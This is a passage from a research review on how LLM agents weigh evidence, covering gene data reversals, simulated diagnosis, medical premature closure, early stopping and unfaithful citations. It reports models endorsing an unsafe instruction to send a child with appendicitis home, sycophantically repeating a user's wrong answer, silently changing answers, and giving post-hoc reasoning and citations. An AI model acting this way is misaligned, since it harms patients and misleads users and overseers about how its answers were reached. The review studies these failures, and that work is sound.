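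Some agents did roughly that. In another reversed dataset, Sonnet 5 found that RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and attributed its answer to known biology. But most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversal was biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, agents followed the data only 67% of the time.

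To test the role of prior knowledge directly, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Without data, the Claude models' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so the models could still do the analysis. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. The models' knowledge of the genes had evidently competed with the data. The experiment doesn't establish that they gave this knowledge too much weight, because coding the names also removes any good reason to suspect that the file is wrong.

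Competition from memory may also explain why Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, since it knew fewer of the answers in advance. However, part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without reporting that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. The individual figures are also imprecise because there were only 18 questions. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed a reversal runs from 39% to 80%.

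### Working out what a result implies

Agents also fail to use evidence in settings where they cannot have prior knowledge. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. Each diseased organism has one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and observe the traits. It must submit a diagnosis before it can test a treatment.

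Agents were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further along the chain may compensate for the fault.

The researchers could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which experiments would distinguish the true fault from others that fitted the initial symptoms. Agents chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice. Even so, in 91% of sessions the agent ran at least one before giving its diagnosis, usually with many experiments still to come. Only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis.

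To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues took one session for each of 43 organisms, cut each log off just before the diagnosis, and gave it to seven models. They varied how much help they gave the models with it. They also ran tests that used single results without a log.

| What the model received | Range of accuracy across seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two candidate faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
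| The same, with one fault assigned as the current hypothesis to keep or revise | 74–100% |
| The full log, two candidate faults and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The full log and two candidate faults | 51–74% |
| The full log only | 37–77% |

Models could revise a hypothesis when they were given the comparison, and they could find the decisive result in a full log. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out what results to expect from each fault. At that stage, several models did little better than the 50% or so expected from guessing between two candidates.

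These models had trouble working out the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. They also read too much into weak results. When two faults predicted nearly the same result, the models recognised the result as uninformative in only 30% to 53% of cases. They usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the result.

The replay also gives a rough test of whether attachment to an early hypothesis was the main obstacle. All but one of the 43 logs came from Opus 4.6, and the replay showed only the experiments and their results, without the agent's earlier thoughts. If an early hypothesis had been keeping Opus 4.6 from reading the evidence correctly, removing it should have helped, but accuracy was 58% in both the live sessions and the replay. This suggests that the model failed to understand the evidence, although the margin of error is about 14 points either way. An early hypothesis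 could still have done harm by influencing which experiments the agent ran.

Gogleva and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the evidence as unused. In the session they present as an example, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008, but 14 experiments later the agent still diagnosed G008. However, none of its single-gene experiments up to that point separated the two faults decisively by the researchers' threshold. The 91% figure also counts evidence against any alternative fault, even one the agent did not believe in.

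Successful agents tended to raise the true cause's activity in one experiment and lower it in another. Agents diagnosed 71% of cases correctly when they did this, compared with 4% when they changed the true cause in only one direction. Opposite changes may make the evidence easier to interpret, but agents may also have tested a gene more thoroughly because they already suspected it.

### When the earlier answer is still in view

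In an ordinary run, the agent's earlier answer remains in its context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with added advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy. The model could see its first answer in half the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". They could do this because a language model, unlike a person, has no memory of an answer deleted from its context.

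The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first choice and 13.1% when it could. When the advice contradicted its first choice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Simple copying doesn't explain the difference. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model corrected it 74.5% of the time. It changed its own first answer, which was always right, only 8.8% of the time.

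Sticking to an answer is sometimes correct, so Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with Bayes' rule. Suppose it is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 1.7 to 1

or about 63%, and the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, the model lowered its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In this example that would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch when it shouldn't.

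When the model could see its own answer, it still overreacted to criticism, but seeing the answer raised its confidence, and the two errors largely cancelled out. After opposing advice, its final confidence was on average 9 points too high when it could see its answer and 30 points too low when it couldn't, so it was closer to the ideal when it changed its answer less readily. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. However, these are older models, and the advice was a claim with no supporting document.

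Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used documents as evidence. They first asked four open models questions from BrowseComp-Plus without evidence and kept the wrong answers, which gave 1,843 model-question pairs. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation as the assistant's hedged guess, as the assistant's confident answer, or as the claim of a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation.

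They supplied one of four levels of evidence with it. "None" meant no documents. "Neutral" passages were on a related topic but contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one. "Partial" evidence came from relevant documents that didn't state the answer. "Complete" evidence included a passage with the right answer. The table shows, for the confident wording, the percentage of definite answers that repeated the original error.

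| Evidence | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron | Gemma | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 88.9 |
| Neutral | 65.9 | 90.1 | 82.6 | 76.9 |
| Partial | 37.1 | 75.8 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Complete | 2.1 | 27.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Three of the models almost always corrected their error once they saw the right answer. With complete evidence and no reminder of their earlier answer, they got between 93% and 97% of the questions right, even though they had answered every one wrong from memory. Nemotron got 73% right. Its score fell by 16.1 points with the confident reminder and by 32.9 points when the user insisted on the wrong answer.

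The user's insistence also lowered gpt-oss's accuracy by 12.6 points, mostly for a different reason. Among questions it had answered correctly without the reminder, it declined to answer 34 and agreed with the user on 19. Refusing to confirm a false claim is a much less harmful error than agreeing with it, and may simply be a response to how the user phrased the request. Accuracy counts both as errors, so by that measure alone both models would look sycophantic.

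When models had only partial evidence, which is closer to what an agent has in the middle of a search, the wording of the reminder mattered a great deal. Across the four models, 29.5% of definite answers repeated the error after a hedged reminder, compared with 53.2% after a confident one. The experimenters chose the wording, so the confident version carried no extra information about whether the answer was right. Confident wording also discouraged models from admitting ignorance. Gemma declined to answer 383 questions when it had neutral passages and no reminder, but after the confident reminder it gave the old wrong answer to 160 of them. An agent that writes its first guess as a plain statement may therefore make that guess harder to correct later.

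Pagadala and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool, and many errors persisted because the agent never read the evidence. When the conversation contained the wrong answer, 10 of 100 Qwen3.5 runs and 21 of 100 Nemotron runs ended with that answer. In eight of those ten Qwen3.5 runs, the search results included a page with the right answer, but the agent opened it in only three. None of the 21 Nemotron runs retrieved such a page. In a smaller experiment, the researchers put a page with the right answer at the top of the first results, but the agents still opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

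Placing the decisive passage directly in the context worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. But in 19 of 51 such runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start.

### Evidence lost in a long history

In long runs, an agent can also fail to weigh a result because it is no longer in its context. When a log grew too long for the model, the scaffolds used by Ríos-García and colleagues cut earlier tool results to 100 characters. This truncation may have caused some of the failures to revise a hypothesis.

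Log length can't explain the diagnostic failures in the simulated organisms. Those logs were only 1,000 to 1,500 tokens long, and models found the decisive result in them once they had the predicted results for each fault. The runs in Zhang and Li's experiment were also short, with a median of five or six turns.

Some models, though, do have trouble keeping track of evidence. In one part of *ACED-Bench*, the agent sees only its latest result and its own notes. Giving it the full history raised the share of repairs that passed from 41% to 56% for GPT-6 Astra and from 4% to 19% for Qwen3.8-27B. The full history made no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Haiku 5.5.

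A full history also preserves the agent's mistakes. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes runs of Reflexion, a method in which an agent retries a task after writing down what went wrong. On a question about a man's family, the agent already had enough evidence but kept searching for his parents and their siblings, and in all five attempts it mistook his mother for his aunt. The paper proposes storing the source texts separately and answering from them in a single new call that leaves out the intermediate reasoning. That could help when an earlier conclusion keeps the agent from the right answer. It would help less in a case like that of Opus 4.6 with the simulated organisms, where the model diagnosed no better from a clean log than it had during the investigation.

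## Stopping before the evidence is sufficient

If an agent answers too early, it may never retrieve the document that would have changed its answer, and its log will contain nothing that contradicts the conclusion. This makes early stopping hard to detect from the log alone.

### What another search is worth

Ignoring cost, the value of another search is the improvement it brings in the chance of a right answer:

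value of a search = P(right after searching) − P(right now)

Suppose an agent has to choose between two candidates, and its current answer has an 80% chance of being right. It could run a check that contradicts a wrong answer 90% of the time and a right answer 10% of the time. If the agent switches whenever the check contradicts its answer, it will end up right if its original answer was right and wasn't contradicted (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or was wrong and was contradicted (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The check therefore raises its chance of being right from 80% to 90%.

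Now suppose the agent treats the same answer as 95% certain. A contradiction would lower the odds from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so the agent would keep its answer either way and sees no reason to check. It loses the ten points because it started out too confident. Two independent contradictions would lower the odds to about 0.23 to 1, enough to change its answer, so an agent that considers only one search at a time may also stop when two searches would have been worthwhile.

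The agent also has to estimate which other answers are still possible, what the next search would return if each were true, and what the search would cost. Models often find it hard to work out what each explanation predicts, as Gogleva and colleagues found with their simulated organisms. An agent that holds an answer may not consider a rival at all, and then it has no reason to expect a surprise from further searching. (Agents can also search too long, so more searching isn't always the remedy.)

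An agent may not act on its confidence estimate even when the estimate is good. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' decisions to answer or decline barely changed across this range of penalties, even though their stated confidence was informative. On *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models assess their own abilities, models with better-than-chance self-knowledge still failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases involving their weak subjects.

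Some agents follow a fixed routine instead of deciding case by case. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT Deep Research, which always asked one round of clarifying questions before it searched.

### Medical answers without enough information

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models for it. The paper defines the term more broadly, to cover any answer a model gives when it would be safer to ask for details, decline, refuse or refer the patient to urgent care.

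Researchers removed the correct option from 250 questions in MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and from 245 in a similar set, AfriMed-QA. The instructions allowed models to abstain if no option was appropriate. Models still chose an option in 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

The researchers also used 861 health conversations from a benchmark called HealthBench and 191 requests that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model answered when it shouldn't have. The safety prompt encouraged models to abstain when uncertain.

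| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | The same with a safety prompt | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42 | 21 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 65 | 25 | 59 |
| Grok 3 | 75 | 29 | 24 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 48 | 34 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 53 | 45 | 91 |

The safety prompt improved every model's performance on the altered questions, and Grok 3 improved the most. On the unaltered questions, Grok 3 became less accurate, while the other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on average.

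Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to choose an option when the right one was missing, and the least likely to go along with an adversarial request. The tests therefore seem to measure several habits. One adversarial request described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 endorsed the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. In those cases, the model had enough evidence but still followed a bad instruction.

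In the health conversations, models did worst when a patient left out important details and nothing seemed urgent. They answered inappropriately in 73% to 96% of these cases, compared with 5% to 36% when details were missing but the situation was urgent. Some of these answers didn't commit to a diagnosis. For example, when a patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Handler and colleagues give this as an example of premature closure. The models had no tools, so the study measures whether they answer without enough information, not when they would stop a search.

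In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, which ran from the first appointment to long-term treatment planning. In each round, the model requested information one item at a time, then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when they often did not examine genetic results that matter for treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher overall (correlation 0.69), though a more capable model might do both without one causing the other.

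Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the models stayed too close to their first diagnosis. But 156 of 307 correct first diagnoses also lost full marks by the third round, mostly because the final round required a more specific diagnosis. A model that named the right kind of leukaemia but left out its genetic subtype would lose marks without having stuck to a mistake. Some partly right diagnoses probably stayed partly right for the same reason.

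A review of 1,008 samples of the models' reasoning found errors in only 8.8%. The most common were anchoring, premature closure and ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. Other causes could have reduced the number of requests. By the final round, the history could exceed 10,000 tokens, which may have made it harder for models to see what was missing. Requests could also fail, as 17.2% were invalid and 15.2% were for results not yet available. The benchmark cancelled a case after too many wrong requests.

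In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) made it very easy for a model to ask for more information. They divided 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital into three to five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms. Two psychiatrists identified the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified, or judged the whole note insufficient. The model received one section at a time and could either make a diagnosis, which ended the case, or ask for more information and receive the next section.

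Models often gave a diagnosis before the psychiatrists thought one was justified, and they rarely asked for more information unless the prompt mentioned that option. Their premature diagnoses were less accurate than those they gave on time. This comparison may exaggerate the harm of diagnosing early, because a diagnosis can be premature only when the first section of a case isn't enough to support one, and those cases may be harder to begin with.

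The plain prompt asked for a diagnosis without telling models that they could wait, which may explain some of the early diagnoses. In another condition, models received the whole note and were explicitly told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases in which the psychiatrists had judged the evidence insufficient. The instruction reduced premature diagnoses, but it also made models abstain more often when they had enough evidence.

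### Stopping at the symptom in computer failures

When an online service fails, engineers use root-cause analysis to trace the symptoms to the component that caused them, which is often not the one that reports an error. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models and compiled a list of 16 reasoning failures. They then used GPT-5 to look for these failures in 3,073 logs.

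One of the 16 is anchoring, which they also call premature commitment. They say an agent anchors if it fixes on one hypothesis early and names fewer than two reasonable alternatives. They separately list failure to update a belief, which means keeping a claim after later evidence contradicts it. An agent that anchors may never encounter such evidence.

On average, GPT-5 found about five of the 16 failures in each log. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ anchored more often than the Qwen models. When a model anchored, its diagnosis was correct at least 15 percentage points less often, though a difficult fault could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer.

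Anchoring is also different from searching too little, since a model can list several hypotheses without testing any of them. Qwen3 4B explored the system with its tools in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs, while other models did so in about 94.5% on average. Yet the Qwen models had lower rates of anchoring.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, measured directly whether agents had collected the evidence they needed. They produced 754 faults in two online applications and saved what each diagnostic tool returned, so every agent could investigate the same incidents. For each fault, they listed the facts an investigation should establish and the different ways to establish them.

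In one case, a currency service fails because its routing rule requires a label that its servers lack. The agent has to confirm that the service has no working connection to its servers, then compare the rule with the servers' labels. It can look up the rule and labels separately or read a configuration file that contains both. An agent that reads only the rule hasn't confirmed the mismatch, even if it guesses the fault correctly.

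GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases on both applications. In 33.1% of all cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second, its diagnosis was right but the evidence was incomplete. Nearly half of its correct diagnoses therefore lacked some of the required support. Wang and colleagues checked 100 runs of this kind from GPT-5 and two other models:

- In 73 runs, the agent found a revealing error message and stopped without tracing it to its source.
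- In 22, the evidence was still ambiguous and the agent guessed.
- In 5, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the annotations had missed.

Stopping at a revealing error message can be reasonable, since the agents had to submit only the faulty component and the type of fault. But early stopping was less reliable than these correct diagnoses suggest. The published figures imply that GPT-5 was right in about 90% of runs with complete evidence and 54% of runs without it on the first application, and about 96% and 49% on the second.

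Some of that gap comes from the difficulty of the faults. On the second application's hardest faults, GPT-5 made no correct diagnoses and gathered complete evidence in only 2% of cases. It generally had steps left, using an average of 5.6 of the 20 allowed steps on the first application and 7.0 on the second.

### Evidence that cannot answer the question

Looking at evidence first doesn't prevent this problem if the agent fails to judge whether the evidence is relevant. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher on a later date, over periods so short that the result is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable.

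With no market data, models gave a probability 6.5% of the time. This rose to 14.8% when they saw two past prices and 54.0% when they saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. When the panel was visibly for another asset, the rate was only 3.5%. The models generally rejected data about the wrong asset, but many gave a probability based on data about the right one even though it couldn't settle the question.

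A second experiment tested whether the numbers had to be true for models to answer more often. Models gave a probability 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the full panel with figures from a different date, the rate was almost the same, 36.8%. The models' mistake was to treat such indicators as a reason to answer, since even the real ones couldn't predict the price. They weren't at fault for believing the replaced numbers, because they couldn't have detected the substitution.

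Aggarwal counts any stated probability as a commitment, which makes the effect seem stronger than it was. The average stated probability moved only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points away from 50%. With the full panel, only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. Telling a client that the chance is 55% expresses nearly as much uncertainty as declining to answer. The forecasts still had no value, and on a standard measure of error they did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

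Models also differed a great deal. In the second experiment, three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, three other models almost always gave a probability, and four never did. (One of those four mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read.)

When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether the question was knowable, the rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced the rate only to 47.6% and made some models more likely to answer. A rule requiring agents to consult a source before answering would not have helped, because the models already had data.

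### A held answer or a habit of searching little

An agent may stop early because it already favours an answer, or because it saves effort by making few searches on any question. The first kind of agent needs a reason to test its answer, while the second may need training to keep searching until it has enough evidence.

In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ruled out remembered answers as a cause by creating 1,608 questions about invented future events involving real people, teams and companies. One question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund got more playing time from the under-21 players they signed from each other over two future seasons. The answer depends on seven facts about two invented players, including their ages and the minutes they played. A language model acts as the search engine and reveals a fact only when a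 query asks for a single piece of information.

When eight models received all the facts, they answered between 67% and 91% of the questions correctly. When models had to search without guidance, the best score was 38.6%. GPT-5 found an average of 19.2% of the facts and scored 33.2%. It made 8.6 searches per question, although it could take up to 32 turns.

Qwen3-32B shows the clearest sign of a fixed search habit. It averaged 1.9 searches both on the easiest questions, which depend on one to five facts, and on the hardest, which depend on at least eleven. Each search can reveal only one fact, so two searches can cover at most 18% of what a hard question requires. The model could still have guessed, especially when a question offered only two teams, but an agent judging whether it had enough evidence should have searched more on the harder questions. MiniMax-m2.1 did, with searches rising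 from 7.8 on the easiest questions to 14.1 on the hardest.

It is less clear why GPT-5 stopped. Only 12% of its searches returned one of the required facts, so it may have stopped because searching wasn't working. The simulated search engine also gives no useful results for broad queries, which a real one might handle better.

Fan and colleagues' comparison of BrowseComp with questions about recent facts suggested that remembered answers shorten some searches. The parallel-world results show that agents can also stop too early when they have no answer to remember.

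The other studies only partly explain why the agents stopped early. In the psychiatric test, asking for more took the model almost no effort, so saving effort is a less likely explanation there. GPT-5 stopped investigating the computer faults with steps left, which rules out the step limit, but it's unclear whether it had a favoured answer or simply tended to keep investigations short. In the blood-cancer cases, a settled diagnosis, failed requests and a long history could all have reduced the number of requests.

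None of these studies varied both whether an answer was planted and how much effort each search took. A direct test would plant an answer in some runs and not in others, keeping the documents and the effort each search takes the same, and then vary that effort while leaving the planted answer alone. If the agent stops sooner with the planted answer when searches take the same effort, holding an answer causes the early stopping. If it makes equally few searches with and without the planted answer, and fewer still when each search takes more effort, it is probably saving effort.

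## Citations and reasons added after the answer

When an agent stops searching, it writes its answer, usually with citations and some account of how it got there. A reader can open a cited source to check whether it supports the claim, but the result is the same whether the agent found the source before or after settling on the claim. The check therefore can't show whether the agent held its answer from the start.

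*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to make the claim. In the paper's example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. If the model already had the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, a case of post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. A model that looks only for the word "Berlin" might also cite the nightlife document, but a reader could at least catch that mistake.

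### What the reader loses

A correct but unfaithful citation supports the answer even though the model didn't rely on it. A document that names Germany's capital is equally good evidence however the model reached its answer, so a reader who only wants to confirm that fact loses nothing. But readers usually also assume that the agent would have noticed, and told them, if other sources had disagreed. An unfaithful citation gives them no grounds for that assumption.

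Suppose that for one question in ten, some of the documents an agent retrieves seriously contradict its answer. One agent works from its documents and warns the reader about 90% of these conflicts. Another writes from memory, adds citations afterwards and warns about 10% of them. Neither gives false alarms. If a report from the first agent contains no warning, the chance of a hidden conflict is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%

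For the second agent it is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9), or about 9%, barely below the 10% the reader started with. Both reports may cite the same supporting document, and the reader can't tell which agent wrote the report by opening it.

### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by adding text that should make no difference. If a model cites the documents it used, a stray phrase at the end of some other document shouldn't attract a citation. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations, and real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

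1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and marks which document each phrase comes from.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a document that the model didn't cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document.

The model repeated the phrase in its second answer in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

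These are raw rates, and the model might have cited some of the altered documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they left out the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites document | words planted) − P(cites document | words not planted)

The researchers used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required it to end each sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

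For documents that the model had ignored, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The control matters more for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these 79% to 90% of the time after planting, but the control rate was 100%, so the high rate doesn't show that planting caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

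The table gives the main result, the percentage of claims whose citation moved to a previously ignored document. The first three question sets use Wikipedia, and the last uses other web text.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
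| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven (14%). That fits two of the three sets, and combining all three gives about one in eight. The comparable figure for Command R+ was 57%. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, which explains part of the gap but can't explain most of it. If 60% of answers repeated the phrase, counting only those answers would raise a rate of 14% to at most about 23%. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document without dropping the real source.

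Neither figure estimates how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test misses cases where a model answers from memory but cites the right document and keeps that citation. A model that did take its answer from the passage about Ledger may also attach the wrong number by mistake, which doesn't mean it had the answer beforehand. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that one. They didn't check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

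The other three columns show search agents trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no detectable difference from the base model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement, which would have been surprising anyway because the reward doesn't check citations.

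Khan and Bhuyan switched off the search tools and gave every model the same five passages, so the comparison doesn't cover how these agents cite after running their own searches. In this setup, Search-R1 declined to answer 24% to 52% of the questions, compared with 17% to 37% for the base model, which means the models also answered somewhat different sets of questions.

### Changing a fact in the passages

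A more direct test is to change what the documents say, as Zhang and Li did with gene data. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false number everywhere in the passages and asked again. If the model still gave the old number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

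Qwen2.5-7B was asked when the Seljuk Empire began and given passages altered to give the year as 1866. It answered 1037 and cited two of the passages. In such tests of six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

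It was reasonable to keep 1037, since 1866 is absurd, but not to cite passages that gave a different date. Because larger changes made the false date less plausible, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 16.3% of the time when that date was 120 to 200 years from the truth, compared with 4.6% when it was two to five years away. An early version of the experiment left the true date visible in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The model answered from memory 18.7% of the time before this was fixed and 8.2% afterwards.

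A model that knows an answer doesn't necessarily write from memory. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could state the original number for 220 of the claims, but when given the altered passage, it followed the passage on 191 of those. A high score without passages therefore doesn't establish that a model answers from memory and adds its citations afterward.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims from memory with entailment models, which judge whether one text supports another, but the models did no better than chance. They argue that no such check can work, because a model answering from memory picks a source that supports its answer. This is a good argument for ordinary documents, where the cited passage does support the claim, but it doesn't explain their own result. In the altered passages, the cited text contradicted the claim, and a competent checker should have detected the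 contradiction, so the experiment shows that these particular checkers are poor at comparing numbers.

Activations inside one model provide some evidence that citing and answering are partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write the bracket that opens a citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, this likelihood depended heavily on the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question. That activation seemed to encode whether the document had mentioned the same name, and swapping it could restore or remove the citation.

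The activations where the model writes the answer mattered less than expected if the citation depended on how the model had found the answer. When the researchers amplified the components that promote citing, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers barely changed. They infer that a shallow matching process can produce the citation in parallel with the answer. But they studied one small model, mostly with a single document, and didn't trace how it produced the answers, so they can't say how much answering and citing overlap.

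### Systems that look for sources afterwards

Some systems are designed to add sources after writing. RARR, introduced in 2022, takes text a language model has already written, searches for evidence about its claims, and revises the text where the evidence contradicts it. Wallat and colleagues describe citations found after the answer as unfaithful by design, because they can't reflect how the model produced the answer. This is true of claims the system leaves unchanged, but if the system corrects a date because of a source, that source helped produce the corrected claim.

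A system can legitimately look for sources after writing its answer if it presents them as a later check and the check can change the text. Magazine fact-checkers do this with finished articles, without misleading anyone about where the articles came from. The search must also have a fair chance of finding opposing evidence. A system that searches for its own wording and keeps only the pages that agree is just collecting support, and it misleads readers further if it describes those pages as the basis of its answer.

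*VeriCite* (2025) describes a later, related method that drafts an answer with citations from retrieved passages and then uses an entailment model to check each statement against the passages it cites. This can catch unsupported claims, but it would also pass a claim the model wrote from memory if the cited passage supported it.

### Testing the reasons an agent gives

An agent's account of its reasoning needs a similar test, because a model steered into a decision will often invent reasons for it. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) recorded a GPT-4o agent's reasoning, replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, and let the agent continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged how similar the new answer was to the original. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of maths questions.

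Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning is largely for show when the agent already knows the facts. But the step substituted into the agent's reasoning was usually false, and a sensible agent should reject it. In one case the new first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer. Khanzadeh notes that agents often spotted the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original view, so the later reasoning may have restored the answer. The sample size is also unclear, because Khanzadeh mentions 500 questions in the setup and 30 reasoning traces in the discussion.

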